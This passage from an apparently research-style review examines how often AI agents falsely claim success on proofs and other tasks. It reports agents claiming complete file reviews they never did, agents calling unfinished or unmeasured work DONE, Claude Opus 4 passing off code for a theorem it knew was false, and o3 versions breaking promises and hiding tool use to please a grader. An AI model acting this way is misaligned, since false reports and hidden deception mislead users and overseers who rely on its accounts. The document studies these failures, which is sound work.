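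Using GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 90 of the 100 FATE-X problems. No model in the original *FATE* experiments had solved any. The improvement comes partly from better models and partly from h1 letting a model search the library and revise its proof after each error.

### One agent repeats another's claim

In larger projects, a lead agent may assign lemmas to other agents and write the final report from what they send back. If one agent wrongly reports that its lemma is proved and the lead agent repeats the claim without checking it, the final report is false even though the lead agent wrote no faulty code.

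The closest documented case comes from h1, where the agent that writes the proof does not remember its earlier attempts. After each rejection, a second model reads the record of the attempt and writes a summary for the next one. Moalla and colleagues found that this summary sometimes stated an unverified claim as fact. The agent then started its next attempt from that claim, with no memory of the earlier uncertainty.

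The researchers responded with a rule that the summarizing model may state as fact only the file's contents and the checker's exact feedback. It must attribute everything else to the agent, for example by writing that the agent concluded the theorem was false, but the checker has not confirmed this.

The example in the rule is a belief about mathematics, so it doesn't show a lead agent repeating a false claim that a proof is complete. But the same thing could happen to such a claim if "the agent believes it has proved the lemma" were shortened to "the lemma is proved". The summarizing model also made the opposite error when it treated an unfinished file as a final failure.

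A single agent can mislead itself in a similar way. The Galois post describes conceptual mistakes that caused no build errors and that the author did not notice at first. Claude Code wrote its misunderstanding into code comments, which Lean ignores, and then relied on them when it returned to the file. These mistakes were rare, but they took so long to sort out that the author thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

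### Honest gaps and the word "final"

An unfinished proof with a confident title can look like a false success claim. For example, Claude labeled Cook's partial-fractions file "v11 — final" even though it had marked gaps in the proof. The five marked sections contain six placeholders, all in two lemmas. The proof of the main theorem has three short steps and no placeholders, so Lean's warnings would point to the lemmas and not to the theorem Cook had asked for.

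One test of whether "final" is a success claim is whether the checker could show it to be false. Lean's output could disprove "this proof is complete" or "no placeholders remain", but not "this is the last version", so by this test the label is not a success claim. It could still mislead someone who reads only the top of the file, or an agent that trusts comments, as Claude Code did in the Galois project.

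A model can openly mark a gap in a proof and still describe it inaccurately. Claude wrote the comment "sorry for now" next to one placeholder, in the part of a proof that handles fractions whose denominator is a unit (1 or −1 among the whole numbers). The code uses an empty sum, which equals 0, as the proposed decomposition of every such fraction, so filling the gap would require proving, for example, that 5/1 = 0. Claude's comment described the gap as temporary, but nobody can fill it without changing the surrounding code.

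In another of Cook's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to claiming a finished proof in a file's header, but its report as a whole was honest. Cook gave it a short calculation from the theory of planetary orbits and asked for a formal proof. After eight rounds the file built, with four placeholders and five added axioms. The opening comment calls the file a "formal proof" of the result, which an audit would contradict. But the closing comment lists all nine assumptions, and Claude also explained the placeholders to Cook, describing the file as a "roadmap" proof.

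Claude's explanation is not fully accurate. It mentions three remaining placeholders, but the file has four. It also presents the gaps as routine and names library lemmas that would close them, but those names are in comments, which Lean does not check.

More seriously, the axioms contradict each other, so Lean could derive any statement from them. They concern Kepler's equation, M = E − e·sin E, which relates a planet's position to the time, and they assert that a differentiable function recovers E from M. This is true when e, which measures how stretched the orbit is, is at least 0 and less than 1, but Claude's axioms omit that condition and cover every real e. When e = 2, the right-hand side is 0 both at E = 0 and near E = 1.9, and no continuous function can recover E for every M. The closing comment describes the axioms as standard consequences of a well-known theorem.

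Cook's third experiment, on formulas for rotations in space, produced a file with no placeholders or added axioms after four rounds. Its header describes the file as a "verification", but the headers of the other two files, which are incomplete, sound at least as finished, so readers can only tell which file is complete from the code.

### Submitting a proof is not claiming success

Submitting a proof to a checker can also look like a claim that the proof is finished. In h1, every round ends when the harness submits the file to the checker. Moalla and colleagues warn that a submission does not mean the model judged its proof complete. If the model reaches its step limit, the harness forces it to submit. If the model takes too long to respond, the harness submits the current file and records "thinking timeout" as the reason. If the model stops using its tools with steps left, the harness closes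 the round and asks for a submission, which the researchers describe as pausing, not finishing.

To tell these cases apart, the submission tool prompts the model to explain why it is submitting. The model makes a false success claim if it writes that the proof is complete and the checker rejects the proof. If it instead writes that it has run out of steps with two goals still open, the rejection only confirms its report.

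Counting every rejected submission as a false success claim would greatly overstate how often models make them. One successful attempt in h1 went through 1,123 rounds of rejection and summary before the checker accepted the proof. It would count as more than a thousand false claims, even if the model had described each file accurately.

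## How often models make false success claims

To count false success claims, a researcher must know whether the model's final message in each attempt claimed success and whether the checker accepted the proof. Papers on formal proof routinely report the checker's verdicts, usually as pass rates, but none appears to compare them with the models' final messages, so nobody yet knows how often models falsely claim to have finished a formal proof.

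Researchers have made this comparison for other agent tasks, such as reviewing files, designing mechanical parts and setting up software tools. The rates range from about 3% to 100%, partly because agents behave differently on different tasks and partly because the studies divide the same kind of count by different totals.

### Three measures

There are three natural ways to turn a count of false success claims into a rate:

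- **False claims as a share of rejected attempts** is how often the model claims success when its proof has failed.
- **Claim precision** is the share of success claims that the checker confirms.
- **False claims as a share of all attempts** is how often a false claim turns up in the whole body of work.

Suppose two models each make 200 attempts, and both claim success whenever the checker accepts their proof. They differ in how often they fail and in what they write when they fail.

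| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, success claimed | 120 | 190 |
| Rejected, success claimed | 30 | 8 |
| Rejected, no success claimed | 50 | 2 |
| False claims as a share of rejected attempts | 30/80 = 37.5% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Claim precision | 120/150 = 80% | 190/198 = 96% |
| False claims as a share of all attempts | 30/200 = 15% | 8/200 = 4% |

Model A correctly reports failure in 50 of its 80 failed attempts, while Model B does so in only 2 of its 10. But Model B fails so rarely that its success claims are more reliable. Claim precision, the share of success claims that are true, is the relevant measure for someone who has just read "the proof is complete". One in five of Model A's success claims is false, compared with one in 25 of Model B's.

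The measures are linked by the pass rate. If a model proves a share *p* of the theorems, claims success for all of these, and also claims success in a share *f* of its failed attempts, then:

- false claims as a share of all attempts = (1 − *p*)*f*
- claim precision = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Model B has a *p* of 0.95 and an *f* of 0.8. If it proved only 60% of a set of harder theorems and *f* stayed the same, 32% of all its attempts would end in false claims, and its claim precision would fall to 65%. Both figures are worse than Model A's. High claim precision on easy theorems is therefore weak evidence of high precision on hard ones, where people have more reason to ask for help.

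The share of rejected attempts doesn't depend this directly on the pass rate, but it is hard to estimate for a strong model. Model B's 80% comes from only ten attempts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%.

None of the three measures penalizes a model for not reporting a proof it has finished. A model could avoid false claims by never claiming success, but its messages would then be useless. A study should therefore also report how many of the accepted proofs the model said were finished.

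### Why pass rates for formal proofs are not enough

In the Coq pilot study by Ryan and colleagues, Gemma 4 did best of the six models, with 12 accepted proofs out of 100. Llama 3.3 had 8, DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite had 1, and the other three had none. The researchers scanned each proof for forbidden commands, compiled it in its original project, listed its assumptions, and ran `coqchk`, a separate program that rechecks compiled Rocq files.

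The verdicts are therefore reliable, but the prompt asked only for the proof, so there were no messages to compare with the verdicts. If the models had written messages, Gemma could have claimed success in all 88 of its failed attempts or in none of them. Assuming it also claimed success in its 12 successful attempts, its claim precision would have been 12% in the first case and 100% in the second, with the same pass rate in both.

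Many of the failures would not have included a claim that the proof was complete, because the answer hit the length limit before the proof ended. This happened in 98 of Qwen 3.5's 100 answers.

A pass rate sets an upper limit on how often a model can falsely claim success. Codex, with GPT-5.4, made ten attempts at each of the 100 Rocq theorems that Zhou and colleagues chose, and failed in 53 of the 1,000 attempts, so at most 5.3% of its attempts could have ended in a false claim. Claude Code, with the weaker model Qwen3.5-Flash, succeeded in 24.2% of attempts, so its limit is 75.8%. The pass rates don't show what the agents wrote when they failed.

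Counts of leftover placeholders are a slightly closer measure of false success claims. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 returned proofs that compiled for 15.1% of the statements from MATH-500, a set of school-competition problems, but only 7.3% had a proof without the placeholder `sorry`. Slightly more than half of the proofs that compiled were unfinished. Kimina-Prover, another prover, left no placeholders in proofs that compiled. These figures show how far someone can trust a successful build from each model, but not whether either model would have described an unfinished proof as complete.

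### Records that would allow a direct count

Some projects already collect much of the data needed to count false success claims. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), agents that work on Lean proofs give each theorem one of three labels. PROVED means the agent has a proof that compiles without `sorry`, PARTIAL means it has closed only some of the goals, and FALSE means it has found evidence that the theorem is unprovable as formalized. PROVED is a success claim in the strict sense, and a fixed label is easier to count than a sentence in a message. Comparing every label with an independent build would give all three measures.

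Vals AI's *ProofBench* lets a model search Mathlib and test code in Lean before submitting one final proof for each problem. This makes a submission closer to a success claim than in the h1 harness, where a model may submit hundreds of times. However, a model that hasn't found a proof may still submit its best attempt. The logs could help distinguish these attempts from success claims by showing whether Lean had accepted the proof before the model submitted it.

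Anyone counting false success claims would also have to decide which rejections to include. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* describes experiments in which the evaluation harness rejected any proof that imported extra files, because an import can hide a changed definition. Some of Rocq's automation tactics need an import, so the harness could reject a valid proof. An agent that claimed success for such a proof would have broken a rule of the experiment, but the proof would still pass the checker. The experimenters later avoided this problem by loading the tactics in advance.

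An agent's tools can also be wrong. In the same project, an early version of `auto_close`, a tool that tries standard tactics on a goal, reported the goal as closed when a tactic had made no progress. An agent that repeated this to its user would be making a false success claim, but the error would have started in the tool. A count of false claims should include such cases, but a study of why models make false claims should treat them separately.

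Timing also matters, because a faulty proof becomes a false success claim only when the model reports it as finished. In an example from *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), an agent wrote a Rocq proof with no placeholders, compiled it and got an error, but had not yet reported anything.

### OverclaimBench: reports of files that agents never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents tell the truth about what they have read, using a task outside formal proof. In their test, OverclaimBench, they gave each agent a folder of files to review and asked for a one-page brief that included how it had scoped the review. They then compared the brief with the record of the agent's tool calls.

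It has five scenarios: a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, a check on whether software is ready for release, a plan for a software team's next round of work, and a review of mathematical proofs. The number of files ranges from 100 to 519. They all fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model in the study, so a lack of space does not explain any files those models skipped.

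The researchers tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, with 20 runs per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as touched if the agent's tools had output at least one line unique to that file. The test is lenient, since an agent could read one line of a long file and get credit for all of it. Even so, in 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file untouched.

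| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Incomplete, and the report disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, and the report did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, and the report claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The last row alone, at 52.8%, is the closest equivalent of a false success claim. An agent that summarizes its work on a proof without mentioning an open lemma may mislead its reader, but it has not stated that the proof is complete. The 52.8% is therefore the figure to compare with false claims as a share of rejected attempts.

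The distinction between explicit false claims and silence matters most for Grok-4.6. It explicitly claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but it didn't mention the gap in another 54. Its rate is about 10% if only explicit claims count and about 76% if silence counts too.

The results also include a real case like that of Models A and B, in which the ranking depends on which runs are counted. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 48, so Fable 5 had the lower rate across all runs. But only 53 of Fable 5's runs were incomplete, against 75 of Sonnet 5's, so Fable 5 had the higher rate among incomplete runs, at 73.6% against 64.0%. The comparison omits claim precision because the researchers did not classify the claims in runs that touched every file.

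The researchers used tool logs to determine which files an agent had touched. They then gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, each report and the list of touched and untouched files, and had it judge what the report claimed. To test its consistency, they had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight more times, and it gave the same answer every time for 705 of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had claimed a complete review or had just failed to mention that the review was incomplete. This consistency doesn't show that the judgments were correct.

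False claims of a complete review also tended to hide missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their readers knew that part of the work remained.

The researchers chose these tasks partly because they lead agents to overclaim, and they warn against applying the rates to agent work in general. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the researchers made the collections large and spread the evidence for defects across several files.

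#### The proof-review scenario

One of the five scenarios concerns mathematics, although it does not use a proof assistant. The agent receives 240 prose proofs and must decide whether the collection is ready for sign-off. Three of the proofs contain a planted wrong step. This scenario has the most text of the five, and each of the twelve models did it 20 times.

Agents disclosed incomplete reviews more often in this scenario than in the others, but some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof, reported that it had read all 240 in full, and found none of the three errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 21 proofs and wrote that it had "cross-checked" the 240 files. Smyth and colleagues class this as an omission because "cross-checked" does not quite mean "read in full".

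Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that its review was partial. It said that it had read 74 proofs line by line, listed how many came from each folder, and described 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It found two of the three errors. GPT-5.6-sol found all three; it opened all 240 files but read only 57% of the lines.

A model can open a proof without checking it. In a separate exercise, the researchers gave a model a single file containing a defective proof. In some runs the model approved the proof after restating the wrong step in its correct form, without mentioning the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the defective step had none. Reading the tool log won't expose this claim, because the model did open the file, so a person has to compare the report with the mathematics.

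#### When agents delegate the reading

A second experiment tested whether agents report more accurately when they share the work with subagents, which are other agents that do part of the job and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models on the same scenarios, telling them to use subagents in 600 runs and not to use them in another 600.

When agents used subagents, they touched more of the files, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. Misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31% because fewer reviews were incomplete. Among the incomplete reviews, though, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so neither percentage alone shows the full effect of delegation.

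### Mechanical parts: claims before and after measurement

Design software is a closer parallel to a proof checker, because a program can measure what the model has made. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, asked four models to write code for 13 mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Each model tried each part three times under each set of conditions, for 156 attempts per set. A geometry program then measured each part and compared it with the specification.

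The study's main figure is the rate of silent failures, in which the code produces a valid solid and the agent claims that the part is done, but the part fails at least one check. When agents had one chance to write the code and could not run it, 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) were silent failures.

That figure leaves out false claims about parts that never built, on the grounds that a crash is easy to notice. For proofs, the same rule would count a claim about a file that builds with `sorry` in it, but would ignore a claim that everything is fixed when Lean still reports errors. Both are false success claims by the definition used for proofs. The counts that Rodrigues and colleagues give make it possible to include both kinds and to work out all three measures:

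| | One attempt, no measurements | Agent must see measurements before claiming | Separate checker role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success claims | 153 | 126 | 89 |
| False success claims | 55 | 5 | 4 |
| As a share of failed attempts | 55/56 = 98% | 5/35 = 14% | 4/60 = 7% |
| Claim precision | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| As a share of all attempts | 35% | 3% | 3% |
| Correct parts not claimed | 2 | 0 | 11 |

Without measurements, the agents claimed success in 55 of their 56 failed attempts. They had no way to tell that the part was wrong, and their stated confidence averaged 0.97 out of 1. The prompt asked them to report DONE only if they believed the part met every requirement.

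In the middle column, the agent could revise its code several times, and the software accepted a claim only after the agent had seen measurements of the final version. These measurements gave dimensions without a pass or fail verdict, so the agent still had to compare them with the specification. False claims fell from 55 to 5.

The right-hand column shows a different way to reach the same precision. One copy of the model planned the part, another wrote the code and a third decided whether the part was done. This arrangement produced only four false claims, but it left 11 correct parts unapproved and made no more correct parts than the agents that worked without measurements.

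Rodrigues and colleagues also tried giving agents the same measurements while letting them claim success for code they had not yet measured. Claim precision was then 68%, barely better than with no measurements. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, although that difference alone was of borderline statistical significance. The improvement seems to have come mostly from requiring the agent to measure the final version before claiming success.

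Inspecting the work did not always prevent a false claim of success. One agent had to make a bushing, a hollow cylinder, with a hole through its full length of 30 millimetres. The measurements showed that the hole stopped at 15 millimetres. In its final reply, the agent noted that the hole was only half as long as it should be, but still ended with DONE.

The verdicts in this study are less certain than a kernel's. When the researchers regraded 519 attempts with stricter checks, 18 went from pass to fail. One part, an L-shaped bracket with an ambiguous specification, accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three columns. Measuring first still had an advantage when the bracket was left out.

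### Software analysis: an agent that always claimed success

The third study, *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026), gives the simplest contrast between claims and results. It used 35 tasks, each of which paired an open-source program with an analysis tool, such as one that searches for bugs or measures performance. The agent had to install the tool, build the program and run the analysis. The researchers then reran the agent's setup and compared its output with a reference they had prepared by hand.

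Mini-SWE-Agent, a general-purpose coding agent, claimed success on every task in all three of its runs with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers checked one of these runs and confirmed that the agent had completed 20 of the 35 tasks (57%), so 43% of its claims were false. With a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, the agent again claimed success on every task, and the researchers confirmed 9% of those claims. Because the agent always claimed success, users couldn't tell from its claims which tasks it had completed.

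The other results don't support such exact calculations. Bouzenia and colleagues averaged the claims over three runs but checked the work in only one. One combination of agent and model claimed success on an average of 30% of tasks, while the researchers confirmed success on 40% in the run they checked. It may not have claimed all its successes, or that run may have been better than the other two.

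The agents often stopped after a superficial sign of success. Some declared the task complete after checking that the tool could print its version number, while others ran it on a small example instead of the real program. A successful Lean build can be similarly misleading.

### System cards and everyday use

Anthropic and OpenAI both look for false reports of success before they release a model, and they describe the results in system cards, which set out a model's tests and known problems. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors seen in coding work. Smyth and colleagues cite the cards to show that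 the developers recognize the problem, not to give rates. None of these categories is specific to proofs.

In OverclaimBench, the three Claude models claimed a complete review in 65% of their incomplete runs, and the three GPT-5.6 models did so in 48%. When unmentioned gaps are also counted, 73% of the Claude models' incomplete runs were misleading, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6. A developer's score for false completion claims could therefore look good or bad depending on whether it includes omissions.

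Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 sessions of everyday coding-agent use. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment, in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted. Because this is a percentage of episodes, it doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report.

### How far these rates apply to proofs

The studies give good reason to expect false success claims in proof work. Agents from several companies reported work they had not done, even though the tasks were feasible and nobody had instructed them to deceive. In OverclaimBench and the bushing case, the agent's own records already contained evidence against its claim. The forum reports of Lean agents announcing success too early describe the same behavior.

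The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that false success made up 3% to 75.8% of failures, depending on the setting. Nothing happens when an agent skips a file in an OverclaimBench review, whereas Lean prints errors and `sorry` warnings. An agent that runs Lean on its final file is closer to the designers that had to measure their parts first, but Lean's output also shows directly whether the proof has gaps. Such an agent would probably make false claims in far fewer than 98% of its failed attempts. A model that writes a proof without access to Lean is closer to the designers that could not measure anything.

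Large formalization projects may be more like the file reviews. An agent reporting on hundreds of lemmas, many proved by other agents, has to keep track of which ones it has checked. It can call the project complete without having opened every file or read every warning, as the agents in OverclaimBench did.

When a task comes with a fixed formal statement, a proof checker can determine whether the proof is complete. This would mostly remove a difficulty in the other studies, where the designers of the mechanical parts had to argue about what one specification meant, and Bouzenia and colleagues had to inspect each result by hand. Someone would still have to decide which messages count as success claims, unless the agent had to choose from fixed labels such as PROVED and PARTIAL.

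A direct count would also need theorems hard enough for the model to fail on. In Zhou and colleagues' test of Codex on 100 theorems, 53 of the 1,000 attempts failed, and 40 of those failures came from four theorems that Codex failed to prove in all ten attempts. A researcher could read the final messages from all 53 failures in a day, but the resulting rate would mostly describe how one agent reports on four theorems.

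## Why models report success they have not achieved

A model that calls an unfinished proof complete may have no evidence of the gap. It may also overlook evidence in its context, or detect the gap but leave it out of its message. Researchers have proposed causes for each case, mostly from work on software and general reasoning, and several could contribute to the same false claim.

### The model did not see the checker's verdict

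The simplest explanation is that the model did not receive the checker's full output. It may have no way to run the checker, or may stop without running it. Its code editor may also pass on only part of the output, which was one explanation Lean users gave for Claude 4's false announcements.

The best support comes from the study of mechanical parts, where false claims became rare once agents had to look at measurements of the final version before claiming success. The measurements would have made little difference if the agents were going to claim success regardless of what they saw.

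Ignorance only partly explains why a model that has not run Lean writes that a proof is complete, since it could instead write "I have not compiled this". Smyth and colleagues also cite documented cases of agents claiming actions they never took, including cases from a 2025 investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3. Missing output can't explain these claims, because the agent's own record shows which commands it ran.

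No published study appears to measure how many false claims about proofs occur because the model didn't run a check. This would be easy to count from the logs, which show whether the agent ran the checker after its last edit. The number may be small for agents that work in a command line, because they nearly always check something.

### The model ran a check but missed the error or could not fix it

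The evidence on command-line agents comes from *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, a September 2026 study that ran ten models on 89 tasks, three times each. For each attempt, three language models read the record and located the moment when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests to see whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it.

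| What the researchers measured | Average of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent then checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Incorrect solutions in which a check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Exposed errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |
| Solutions with no error exposed that were in fact correct | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |

The agents almost always checked their work, although their basic instructions did not tell them to. But checking led to a successful repair for only about 29% of incorrect solutions (each model's detection rate multiplied by its repair rate).

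One of the successful repairs was to a Rocq proof that n + m = m + n. GLM-5.2 had to show that m + 1 = (m + 0) + 1, given the hypothesis m = m + 0. It used the hypothesis to rewrite the goal, which added another "+ 0" to both sides, and Rocq rejected the proof. GLM-5.2 read the error and removed the "+ 1" from both sides, which left exactly the hypothesis to prove. It compiled the new version successfully before it stopped.

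Stronger models were not better at finding their own errors. Checks exposed 49.6% of GPT-5.5's incorrect solutions, compared with 69.8% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are harder to find. But GPT-5.5 fixed 75.5% of its exposed errors, while Qwen3.5-9B fixed only 23.7%.

The labeling instructions counted an error as exposed if the output showed it, even if the agent initially overlooked it. The failed repairs therefore include both errors that were too hard for the agent to fix and errors it never noticed. An agent that knows it is stuck can say so, but one that has overlooked the error will probably report success. The researchers did not record what the agents claimed. They also used only one agent framework, and their labeling models matched human-reviewed labels 77% to 87% of the time on a sample of 20 attempts.

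Most of these tasks had nothing like a proof checker, so the agents had to devise their own tests. A wrong solution can pass a narrow test, which helps explain why only about half of the solutions that passed were correct. An agent that has a fixed formal statement, builds the file and audits its axioms has a much stronger test, so it should miss fewer errors. But an accurate error message does not make a hard theorem easier to prove. Proof agents are therefore likely to know more often that they have failed, and the terminal study does not show what agents write when they know this.

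Models can, at least partly, learn to check their work. The researchers trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model took over a smaller model's first complete solution, checked it and repaired it. The share of tasks the smaller models solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Some of this gain came from better first solutions, but more came from what the models did afterwards.

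### The model's judgment of a step depends on the context

A model can also write a step that it would reject if it saw it elsewhere. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found this in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, using ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check and complete formal proofs. The main proof language is simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The problems use abstract symbols, so remembering a theorem does not help. A program checks each proof, tolerates small slips in notation and identifies the first real logical error.

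Suppose a model's proof says "A implies B, and B is true, so A is true". This is invalid, because B could be true for some other reason. A researcher can ask the same model separately whether A follows from those two facts. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that models often reject such inferences in isolation, even though they used them in their own proofs.

The researchers measure this with an Epistemic Stability Index, which captures how consistent a model's outputs are across related tasks, such as the inferences in its proofs and its separate judgments about whether one statement follows from others. A stable model can still be inaccurate, since it could in principle accept the same invalid rule everywhere. Even the leading models were highly unstable, including some that did well on individual tasks.

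ProofGrid also tests calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, on the task of filling gaps in equational proofs. The test groups answers by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share that are correct. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found large gaps in many models, and overconfidence was the most pronounced problem. They conclude that accepting only answers above some confidence level is unreliable.

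These findings suggest that a model could call a faulty proof complete without any motive to mislead. It could accept a wrong step because the step fits the surrounding argument, and then report that the proof is finished. Something similar may happen when models review proofs. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation and not an established mechanism, that a model sometimes reconstructs the familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. This would explain why the model certified a wrong step after restating it correctly.

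This explanation is weaker for an agent that has run Lean. The kernel rejects an invalid step however plausible it looks, so the agent has an error message as well as its own judgment. ProofGrid tests judgments about logic, which is a different task from reading an error message.

### Scoring rewards a guess over an admission

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models bluff for the same reason students do in exams. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* if it answers and 0 if it says "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above 0.

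Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *t*. Here is how this changes the decision for a model with different chances of being right:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50% (lose 1 point) | Threshold 90% (lose 9 points) |
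|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

The argument explains why a model would submit a proof in which it has low confidence. If an evaluation gives one point for a proof that Lean accepts and nothing otherwise, a failed submission scores no worse than submitting nothing. But the argument doesn't explain why a model would falsely report that a proof is finished. If only the checker sets the score, a failed proof gets 0 whether the model writes "complete" or "two goals remain open". A false report can raise the score only if a person or a grading model also scores the report without examining the work behind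 it.

Smyth and colleagues describe how training could lead models to report success they have not achieved. Developers often give a whole attempt a single score. If a convincing report earns a high score for incomplete work, training reinforces the report along with everything else in the attempt. OpenAI similarly attributes o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

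A model could also learn to make false reports even if no grader ever rewards one. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, a model that has learned to finish tasks earns the same reward as one that has learned to say they are finished. The difference would appear only later, on tasks that are hard to finish but still easy to report as finished. Smyth and colleagues raise both possibilities but test neither.

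Kalai and colleagues make a mathematical argument about incentives. They did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether false claims fell. Many of their examples concern facts a model cannot look up, such as a person's birthday, but a success claim is about work the model has just done, and the record of that work is usually available to it.

### Beliefs about the grader: an experiment on o3

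*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model acts on what it thinks a grader wants. The experiment used versions of o3 from different points in one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and a grader scores its attempts. The run aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

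The researchers trained two copies of each version further on invented documents, such as news articles, to give them opposite beliefs. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both sets described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, not how any model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

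Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed how often the model broke its promise by 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 points late in it. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader rewards completion, so it had not learned to break promises from the documents. Its behavior changed much more when it believed the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference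 early and a large one late.

In one example, the late version recalled what the grader and the leadership wanted, described its plan as "explicit deception", and used the tool without telling the user. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

Breaking a promise about a tool is dishonest, but it differs from falsely reporting that work is finished. The experiment also covers only one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed the model in ways the researchers did not intend. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Kalai and colleagues measured claims about proofs.

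If rewards cause false claims, changing the rewards should make false claims less common. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still claimed a complete review in about half of the OverclaimBench runs where their review was incomplete. This result doesn't show whether the training helped, because there is no comparison model that went without it.

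### Claude and the false theorem

One documented case does involve a proof. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes training episodes in which it had accidentally given the model an impossible task. In one, the user asked for a Lean proof that all real numbers x, y and z satisfy

6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

This is true when none of the numbers is negative, so the problem may be missing a condition. It fails when all three are −1, because the left side is then 18 and the right side is −3 × (−3 + 3) = 0.

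Claude Opus 4 found this counterexample in its reasoning and concluded that the theorem was false. It considered giving the user the counterexample. It also considered using `sorry`, but noted that the user did not want this. It then planned to use `sorry` with a comment that the theorem appeared to be false if nothing else worked, but decided that the user "might not like having comments". Its final answer presented Lean code as a proof and did not mention the counterexample. Anthropic shortened the code in the card but describes it as a plausible-looking attempt to prove a theorem that the model knew to be false.

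The card does not quote Claude saying that the proof was complete, so by a strict definition this is a failure to disclose a problem, not a false success claim. A user who asked for a proof and received this code would still probably believe it was a complete proof, at least until they ran it.

Several of the proposed causes do not fit this case. The transcript shows no run of Lean, but Claude did not need one to know the proof would fail. It had also judged the theorem correctly. Its reasoning refers to what the user wanted and never mentions a grader, although a model can learn to please users because graders reward doing so. This is one example from a review of training episodes, and Anthropic does not report how often such answers occurred.

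### Hallucination, overclaiming or dishonesty

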